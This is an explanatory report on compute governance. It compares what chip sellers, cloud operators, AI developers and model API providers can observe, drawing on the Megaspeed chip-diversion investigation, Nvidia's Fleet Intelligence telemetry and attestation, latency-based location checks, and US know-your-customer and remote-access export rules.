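# What chip sellers, cloud operators, AI developers and model API providers can each observe

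## The four kinds of company and what it means to observe

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large numbers of specialised computer chips. Four kinds of company handle those chips and the work done on them. The first sells the chips, the second installs them in data centres and rents out their use, the third builds AI models on them, and the fourth runs finished models and sells the answers.

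A government can learn a little about this activity from outside. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that the largest data centres use so much power and land that nobody can hide them from satellites or power grid operators. But a satellite image doesn't show who rents the machines, what they are calculating or what the finished model can do. To learn that, a government has to go to the companies, each of which can observe a different part.

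### From the chip to the answer

The chips discussed here are accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another family. Nvidia designs its accelerators, but other companies manufacture them, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

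The chip seller usually ships a finished accelerator to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts several accelerators in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Distributors may then resell the machine. So the chip seller's customer is often a firm that will never use the chip, which can be sold two or three more times before it reaches the end user, the organisation that uses it.

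The server goes into a data centre, which supplies the power, the cooling and the fast cabling that lets thousands of accelerators work on one problem. A company that runs a data centre and rents its accelerators to others is a cloud operator. Its customers pay for time on the machines and use them over the internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of renting to cost, because the most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators and few developers want to pay for one up front.

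One such customer is the AI developer, the company that trains a model. The model API provider runs the finished model for the people who want to use it. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. For instance, a law firm's document software might send a contract and a question about it through an API, and the provider would run the model on both and return the answer. The provider may have built the model itself, or it may run one that another company built.

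Cloud operators and API providers both sell services that run in distant data centres, but they differ in who decides what runs there. A cloud operator's customer gets a machine and runs whatever software it likes, while an API provider's customer gets answers from a model that the provider runs. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

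### Training, fine-tuning, inference and the counting of compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer's software gives the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a trained model with further data, usually far less of it, to make the model better at a task or change how it behaves. Inference is using the model to compute an answer to a query, which leaves the weights unchanged. A workload is a particular task on particular hardware, such as one training run.

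All of this work consists of multiplications and additions, so it can be counted. Compute is the amount of calculation done or available, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) distinguish this quantity from FLOP per second, which measures how fast hardware works.

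A worked example gives an idea of the scale. American rules once used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, as the mark of a very large training run. The Nvidia H100, a leading accelerator of 2023, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In practice it manages less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, assumed that the chips would reach 40% of their peak, and calculated that a developer who wanted to finish such a run in 60 days would need at least 48,000 of them:

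48,000 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations

At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, the rent would be about $350 million. Newer accelerators are faster, so the same run now takes fewer of them, but the calculation works the same way.

### The common summary and where it comes from

People who write about AI oversight often say that chip sellers see sales, cloud operators see volume, AI developers see everything, and model API providers see queries. The following sections test that summary one fact at a time, against measurements and cases up to December 2026.

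Its first two lines go back to a proposal for customer checks. In October 2022 the United States restricted the export of advanced accelerators to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same accelerators over the internet. In 2023 Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the government close this gap with know-your-customer checks. The term comes from banking, where the law requires banks to verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns or controls them. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, cloud operators would check any customer whose compute use passed a threshold.

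They argued that once a seller has exported a chip, nobody can call it back or control what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud operator can cut a customer off at any moment. The operator also already knows how much compute each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour (one accelerator for one hour). In a table in their December 2023 comment to the US Commerce Department, they wrote that control over the user of a physical chip extends only to the first sale, while a cloud operator can see the volume of use.

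That table was about control, and it covered observation mainly as a means to it. A seller that cannot stop a chip from being resold might still learn about the resale. The summary omits this difference between observing and controlling.

Heim and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that records that cloud operators already keep and that reveal no customer secrets can indicate both the size of a workload and its type, such as training a large model or running one for many users.

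The summary's "everything" describes what a developer knows about its own models, and an outsider may learn much less. Heim and colleagues note that governments often depend on self-reports, which are developers' accounts of their models that no outsider has checked, and that developers have growing reasons to obscure the results. The United Nations brief also says self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

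### Six things that "can observe" may mean

Much of the disagreement about who can see what comes from the word "can". Suppose a developer rents 48,000 accelerators from a cloud operator for 60 days and trains a model on them. The question of whether the operator can observe the training run has at least six interpretations, and they do not all have the same answer.

The operator certainly has a record of the rental, since its invoice will show about 69 million chip-hours, the type of chip and the dates. Nobody has to install anything to get this information, and Heim and colleagues judge it very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

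How hard the accelerators worked during those hours has to be measured separately. Software can read, from moment to moment, what share of each chip's circuits is busy. Some operators record these readings, and others could but do not. If a regulator asks in June about a run that ended in March, an operator that was not recording during the run will have no readings to hand over.

Operators own the machines that hold a developer's code and training data, but they agree not to look at either without the customer's consent, unless they must do so to keep the system running or the law compels them. Egan and Heim conclude that confidentiality terms leave an operator with only high-level figures. These terms are a contractual barrier, not a technical one, and a legislature can override them. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, raises the possibility that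 governments could require operators to disclose more than usage data, and warns of the harm to civil liberties. Some operators offer confidential computing, a form of hardware protection that hides code and data even from the company that runs the machine. Where that protection holds, a legal order would not be enough to let the operator see them.

An operator that is not allowed to look at a customer's workload can still make inferences about it. If the operator sees that the 48,000 accelerators form a single cluster, work at a steady rate day and night, and exchange little traffic with the outside world, it can reasonably conclude that the customer is training one large model. It could not conclude this from the invoice alone, because the same chip-hours could also be used for a dozen smaller training runs or two months of answering queries. The invoice establishes only the maximum size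 of any one run.

The ceiling can also be well above the true figure. Developers run experiments before and during a project, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total compute used may be two to four times what the training run takes. On that estimate, a customer that used 10<sup>26</sup> operations in all might have put only a quarter to a half of them into the final model, which would leave the training run below a rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

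The operator could know much more about this training run than it could prove to anyone else. A regulator who receives the operator's records has to trust that they are complete and genuine. One possible solution is attestation, a signed statement produced by the hardware itself that proves a fact about its identity, configuration or software. In principle, a developer could use attestation to show a regulator that it ran a certain safety test, or kept a certain dataset out of the training, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered the approach promising in 2024, but nobody had yet fully validated it in commercial data centres.

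The last sense is legal and concerns whether anyone has to report the run. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or above 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained mainly on biological data. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud operators to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. No lasting duty resulted. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that American cloud operators still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. It added that they probably collected some of the information anyway, especially from the largest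 customers.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to American accelerators. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced accelerators if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The duty therefore depends on the movement of chips and on what the company moving them knows about the data centre's customers. If the developer in the example is American-owned, its training run does not trigger the licence requirement, and this part of the rule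 does not oblige the operator to tell anyone about the run, even if it knows all about it.

### One company, several roles

Chip seller, cloud operator, AI developer and model API provider are roles, and one company may hold several of them. Google holds all four. It designs TPUs, rents them out through Google Cloud, trains Gemini and sells access to it through an API. Meta trains models in data centres it runs mainly for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models and sell access to them, and have relied on close partnerships with cloud operators, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

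Heim and colleagues count a company that supplies compute only to itself as a provider. If rules applied only to operators with outside customers, a developer with its own data centre could escape them by calling its training runs internal business. Combining roles also affects how much one company can piece together, so it matters which role each record comes from.

The table below shows the answers the common summary gives when read literally. A few look doubtful at first sight, because a cloud operator presumably knows where its own accelerators are, and a developer whose model runs on another company's servers may never see what people ask the model.

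| Fact | Chip seller | Cloud operator | AI developer | Model API provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | At the sale only | No | Yes | No |
| Who is using them | The buyer only | No | Yes | No |
| How much computing was done, and of what kind | No | Amount only | Yes | No |
| What the work contains | No | No | Yes | No |
| What the model can do | No | No | Yes | No |
| What the model is asked | No | No | Yes | Yes |

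## Where the chips are: what a seller knows before and after the sale

Chip sellers often don't know where their accelerators will end up, even at the time of sale, because they sell to companies that pass the chips on. They can learn something later by sending inspectors or by having buyers install reporting software. The best test of both points is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of sending Nvidia accelerators to China.

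### Buyer, holder, location and use

If someone says a batch of chips "went to Malaysia", they may mean that a Malaysian company bought them, that a company there now has custody of them, that they are physically in the country, or that somebody there is using them. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Megaspeed's ordinary business shows that knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the Singaporean company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in other Southeast Asian countries and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American rules generally allowed this as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, though the November 2026 rule on remote access has since narrowed the permission.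 Shipping the same machines to Shanghai would have been smuggling, but the seller's record of the buyer would have been identical.

Grunewald also describes a longer chain. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a chip seller would have had to trace the servers through at least two unlikely owners to learn who was using them.

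### What a sale puts on record

Server makers sell machines containing Nvidia's chips to data centre operators, either directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025), so several companies hold records of a single chip. Nvidia has an invoice to the server maker. The server maker knows which machine the chip went into and who ordered the machine. If that customer was a distributor, only the distributor knows who bought it next. To trace the chip to its final buyer, someone has to combine these records.

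Nvidia can ask its partners to help locate chips after a sale. Fortune cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought. The request suggests that Nvidia's own records did not show whether they did.

A seller's records can be complete and still contain the wrong name if the buyer supplied false information. In one American case, a man named Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 accelerators from Lenovo for about $160 million, through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. A domestic sale would not have required an export licence,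 so there was no export application to examine. Fortune (2025) reported in July of that year that Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end user of servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

The alleged deception can also involve the server maker's own people. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand's total capacity is only a few hundred megawatts.

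A seller can do that calculation before it ships anything. It knows how many machines the customer has ordered and how much power each one draws, and it can ask where the customer intends to install them. Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg's finding of a similar mismatch at Megaspeed, between the company's declared data centre capacity and the volume of hardware it imported. Grunewald says that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear business use for. The size of an order is only weak evidence, since an honest cloud company that is growing quickly will also order machines before its buildings are ready, but the seller has this evidence while it can still refuse the sale.

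### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from Blackwell, then Nvidia's latest generation. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, attributes these figures to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. The best public count of Megaspeed's chips therefore came from customs data rather than from Nvidia.

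The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. In Singapore, police and customs had opened their own investigation in February 2025. They suspected that Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

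Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave senators his account of the halt in sales on 3 December 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang said Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed. Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes. Huang did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the decision.

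Sealed boxes make this kind of inspection difficult. An inspector can switch on an installed server and have it list the accelerators it contains, but can read only the label on a sealed box. The box is also much easier to move than a working machine.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. Grunewald says that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, says that Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that the count was 50,000 too low. Both accounts draw on Bloomberg's reporting, but in Grunewald's, Nvidia knew about the 50,000 chips and could not locate them, while in Stanciuc's it did not have them on its list.

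The two versions may describe the same gap. If Nvidia's list covered only about 86,000 chips, its inspectors could have located every chip on it and still missed 50,000 that customs officials had recorded. That would fit Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. This is conjecture, but it illustrates why an audit needs a reliable list of sales, and why indirect sales make one hard to compile.

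Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". However, Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. The machines might have moved after a visit, or the list of visits might have been wrong. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day of the count.

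Malaysian trade records reported by Stanciuc show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after it went on the "no sell" list. An Nvidia spokesman said that the ban was still in place and that the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips seems too many for that. Nvidia could have stopped its own sales and the chips could still have reached Megaspeed in at least two ways. They may have left Nvidia before June and spent the following months with a server maker or distributor, or Megaspeed may have bought them through another company.

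Nvidia's statements are also hard to reconcile. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. Nvidia has since said that it had already banned all sales to Megaspeed in June. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia gives to approved cloud operators.

Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips. In a statement of 12 November 2026, it said that it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously", had cooperated with the US authorities and had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Megaspeed is in the best position to produce an inventory because it holds the chips, but it is also under criminal investigation and has an interest in the result. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted seven companies in Singapore,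 Malaysia and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names, according to Hanson (2026), *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*.

Hanson compares two written statements that Huang gave to Congress that week. On 1 December, Huang told two House committees that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Two days later, he told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Unlike the first statement, which is about what Megaspeed did, the second is only about what Huang believed, so it would remain true even if investigators proved that diversion took place. Huang also wrote that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them to China or would do so.

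A seller can reasonably vouch for what it believed at the time of a sale, but a regulator trying to locate 136,000 chips learns little from those beliefs. Huang conceded much of this when he told the committee's chairman that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written statement adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

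### Tracing a machine after it has turned up

Investigators sometimes start with a machine found in China and trace it back through the supply chain. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, was in a Shanghai data centre. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), the rack came to light because a company called Shuoyao had pledged it as security for a loan. Bloomberg traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that buys Nvidia's processors and builds them into servers. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

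Gigabyte responded on 30 November. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), the company said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample. Gigabyte could identify its own machine and say where it had sent it, which is more than an accelerator invoice would show, but it could not explain how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai, and the route remained unconfirmed. It responded only after a lender's paperwork and a news investigation had brought the rack to its attention.

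Tax records can expose a sale in a similar way. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese tax invoices show Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025 for about $92 million. The invoices identify the server models, but not exactly which chips were inside or where Sharetronic got them.

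Trade records give a wider but still partial view. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to 2025 that reached China or Hong Kong through Malaysia, India or Vietnam. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The price Hsu agreed with Lenovo works out at about $23,000 a chip, and at that price the shipments would have contained roughly 600 accelerators.

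Estimates of the total are far higher. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the combined computing power of that many H100 chips), or about a quarter of the compute that it estimates China had legally imported or made for itself. Some allegations may be false or overstated, and some diversion will have gone unnoticed, so Epoch AI adjusts for both when it estimates actual diversion. Even so, the shipments that C4ADS documented individually are evidently a very small part of the trade.

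Governments can improve these records by collecting information at more borders. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice before shipping them. This helps only when exporters declare what they are shipping, and the information goes to the Malaysian government rather than the seller.

### Asking the chip itself

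A machine that is switched on and connected to the internet can send data about itself. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was developing software to do this, mainly to help data centre operators look after their hardware. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

The customer first installs a small program, called an agent, on each server with accelerators. The agent can read the machine's condition but cannot change its settings. Nvidia has published the source code, so customers can check what the agent collects.

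The agent then sends a continuous stream of readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. They include power draw, temperature, memory bandwidth, errors, the state of the connections between chips and how busy each chip is. This is telemetry, and it does not include the customer's code or data. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, which can group together machines enrolled at the same site. (Inferring the type of work from such readings is a separate problem.)

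An attestation check also runs daily or on demand. The agent requests measurements of the accelerator's firmware and configuration, which the accelerator signs using a certificate stored on the device that Nvidia's systems can verify. The agent forwards the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia accelerator running unaltered firmware produced the measurements. It does not establish who owns the accelerator or what country it is in.

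Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of accelerator, but attestation works only on the last two. The H100 and H200, which Hsu agreed to buy from Lenovo, are Hopper chips, and the Super Micro servers in the Sharetronic invoices also contained one or the other. For Hopper chips, the service relies on readings that the chip has not signed, from software running on the customer's own computer. A technically capable customer could in principle send false readings.

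### Estimating location from network delay

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. Latency, the delay between sending a message and getting a reply, limits how far away the replying machine can be.

The limit comes from physics. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. A message has to go to the chip and back, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds can have come from no further than:

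maximum distance = 200 km × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 km × *t*

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to an accelerator that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The accelerator signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The fastest possible reply would take 3 milliseconds. Cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay, so suppose the reply takes 8 milliseconds. The accelerator is then at most 800 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, so the accelerator cannot be there.

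A smuggler can slow a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear further away than it is, but never closer. The smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer on the chip's behalf, but that computer would not have the secret key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signed result. The delay would show that the chip was elsewhere. The method therefore depends on a signature that only the chip can produce, because without one a quick reply shows only that some machine is nearby.

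The method is also better at ruling places out than at identifying a building. A circle with a radius of 800 kilometres around Singapore includes parts of several countries. Measurements from more servers, in different cities, would narrow the area. Near a border, the method may not be precise enough to show which country a chip is in. A data centre in northern Vietnam may be less than 200 kilometres from China, and a 3-millisecond reply to a server beside that data centre would be consistent with a chip up to 300 kilometres away.

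### Buyers with something to hide

Nvidia first announced the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. An accelerator without the agent sends Nvidia nothing through the service. A smuggler could leave it off without standing out, because plenty of honest customers had not installed it either. By the end of November 2026 Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported.

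Nvidia began to make the service compulsory for some customers that month. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud operators that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

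Nvidia can learn more from missing reports if customers are required to enrol their chips. If a customer has to enrol 10,000 accelerators and only 7,000 report, Nvidia has a reason to ask about the other 3,000. Some will have innocent explanations, such as a fault, a power cut or a delayed building. But Nvidia has to know that the customer has 10,000, and with Megaspeed the count of indirect sales was apparently too low. A customer could enrol every chip on Nvidia's list and not mention any that are missing from it.

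The requirement also leaves out many possible buyers. Hao Global bought inside the United States. The companies in the Moonshot filings sold drones and liquor, and might never have presented themselves as cloud operators. Chips that go straight from a warehouse to a smuggler never have software installed.

Legitimate businesses have a strong incentive to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois hardware company with a base in Malaysia, says his firm will adopt the tool if promising to do so helps its customers get approval for GPUs. As more companies like this one enrol, those that don't will become more conspicuous. This may be the largest benefit of the new requirement, though it will take time to appear.

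As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a means of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it. Nvidia's present requirement applies only to some of its own customers, whereas the bill would apply to every exporter of the chips it covers. On 3 December 2026 Hanson reported that Congress was weighing tighter controls on advanced chips and might attach some proposals to a year-end defence bill. It is unclear whether the Chip Security Act is among them.

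### Chips that nobody sells

All of these methods start from a sale, but some accelerators are never sold. Google installs its TPUs in its own data centres, and Meta also designs accelerators for its own use. When such a company moves chips into its own building, there is no outside buyer to check and no invoice to a server maker's customer. A rule requiring chip sellers to report their sales would miss these chips.

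The company makes, owns and operates the chips, so it has excellent information about them. Its staff need to know which building each machine is in so that they can repair it. The common summary understates what this company can see. It also understates what ordinary cloud operators know, since any operator can find the accelerators in its own racks. However, there is no second company whose records an outsider could compare with the first one's.

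Some outside records exist further up the supply chain. Google and Meta pay other firms to manufacture their chips, and those firms know how many they delivered. Customs officials may have a declaration if the chips crossed a border. A regulator could compare the manufacturer's deliveries with the number of chips the company reports having in service. If the company reported far fewer than were delivered, the regulator would have reason to ask questions, but the manufacturer could not say which data centre the missing chips were in.

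## Who is using them: the customer behind the account

A company that runs a data centre knows which accelerators are in the building. It may not know who is using them, because it deals with an account, and several people or companies can use the same account. Cloud operators still know a good deal about most of their customers, and least about those who rent through someone else.

### Four kinds of customer

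Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre operator in Malaysia. The reseller sublets them to a company in Jakarta, a subsidiary of a group headquartered in Shenzhen. The Jakarta company's engineers train a model on them. A leasing firm in Dubai pays the operator's invoices, and an investor in London owns the reseller.

The account holder is whoever opened the account and signed the contract, here the reseller. The paying customer is whoever pays the bill, here the leasing firm. A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, and the reseller's is the investor in London. The end user is the Jakarta company, because its engineers do the work.

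If the operator asks who owns its customer, the reseller can truthfully name the London investor, and the Shenzhen group appears nowhere in the operator's records. To find the group, the operator has to learn that the reseller has a tenant and then find out who owns that tenant. Chip sellers have the same difficulty with buyers such as Megaspeed that rent out what they buy.

### What cloud operators already collect

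According to Heim and colleagues, cloud operators collect customer data for billing, marketing, improving the service and meeting legal obligations, and much of it could also help verify identity. An identity file might contain the items listed in a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024: the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number, and the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer logs in. An operator will have most of this for any paying account.

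Some of these details are easier to fake than others. Anyone can get a new email address or phone number in minutes. A false company name and address take more work, but Hao Global's purchase from Lenovo shows that a determined buyer can supply convincing paperwork. An IP address shows where a connection seems to come from, which a customer can change by routing the connection through a rented computer in another country.

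Payment is harder to fake because a bank has usually done its own checks on the account holder. But a genuine payment identifies only the payer, which in the example is a leasing firm in Dubai.

Cloud operators, like chip sellers, can use the size of an order as a clue to who the customer is, because the customer cannot disguise it. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, renting 2,000 H100s would cost about $88 million a year. An unknown firm with a bill that large is probably renting for someone else.

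### What a closer check adds

Banks check ordinary customers briefly and higher-risk customers much more thoroughly. A cloud operator could apply similarly thorough checks to its largest accounts. It would get company records from an official register instead of relying on copies from the customer, trace the shareholdings up to the ultimate parent, compare the names with sanctions and export-control lists, and ask where the money comes from.

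The most useful question to ask a customer like the Singapore reseller is whether anyone else will use the machines. The operator could contractually require the reseller to name its tenants and report any changes. The reseller might still lie, but the lie would be in writing, and the operator can switch off the reseller's machines.

It would be impractical to do this much work for every student who rents one accelerator for an afternoon. Heim and colleagues want to limit oversight to the small group of frontier customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A check that costs several thousand dollars adds very little to that bill. The operator can also get to know such a customer in other ways, because a company that wants tens of thousands of accelerators has to negotiate for them, often months ahead, and its engineers will be in regular contact with the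 operator's.

Heim and colleagues point out that airlines already have to verify their passengers' identities and keep records of them. The comparison with cloud operators is limited, because an airline can look at the person who boards the plane, whereas a cloud operator sees a login, which the account holder can pass on to anyone.

Customers can also stay below the size that triggers the check by splitting their business between operators. This is difficult for a company training a very large model, which needs its accelerators in one cluster or a few closely connected ones, but easy for a company that wants to answer queries or run many small experiments. Each operator would see an unremarkable customer, and only someone with all their records could add up the total. Some of those operators may be in countries that require no checks, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think their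 scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

### The American proposal of 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal would have required American cloud operators to run such checks. They would have had to find out which customers were foreign, verify who those customers were, and identify their beneficial owners, defined as individuals who have substantial control of the customer or own at least 25% of it. Operators would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

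In the example, an American operator would have had to ensure that the Singapore reseller checked its own customers. The reseller would then have had the Jakarta company's name on file, but the operator might not have.

One of the two orders behind the proposal, Executive Order 14110, ended in January 2025, and the proposal never became binding. The government returned to the problem in November 2026, this time through chip exports.

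### The rule of November 2026

Export controls had treated shipping a chip and renting it out very differently. In 2009 the Commerce Department's BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on chips shipped abroad, saying that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other listed countries, wherever those subsidiaries were. So the Jakarta company in the example could rent 2,000 H100s, but it would have needed an American licence to have them shipped to it.

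The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It applies to customers with headquarters in China, another embargoed country or Macau, and to customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so in principle it makes no difference that the Jakarta company rents through a reseller.

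The requirement applies above a threshold that Morrison Foerster give as 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the official measure of a chip's power: its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. Where a chip can use several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest result counts. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the sum is:

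989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's GB300 is far faster, especially with 4-bit numbers, which it processes at a peak of about 15,000 trillion operations a second:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

The GB300 usually comes in racks of 72, so a customer with three racks is over the threshold.

This is a small amount of hardware by the standards of frontier training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take Heim and Egan's 48,000 H100s 60 days, would take 760 H100s more than ten years. The figure may be low because BIS is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. But it means that operators have to establish the ownership of many more customers than the handful Heim and colleagues had in mind.

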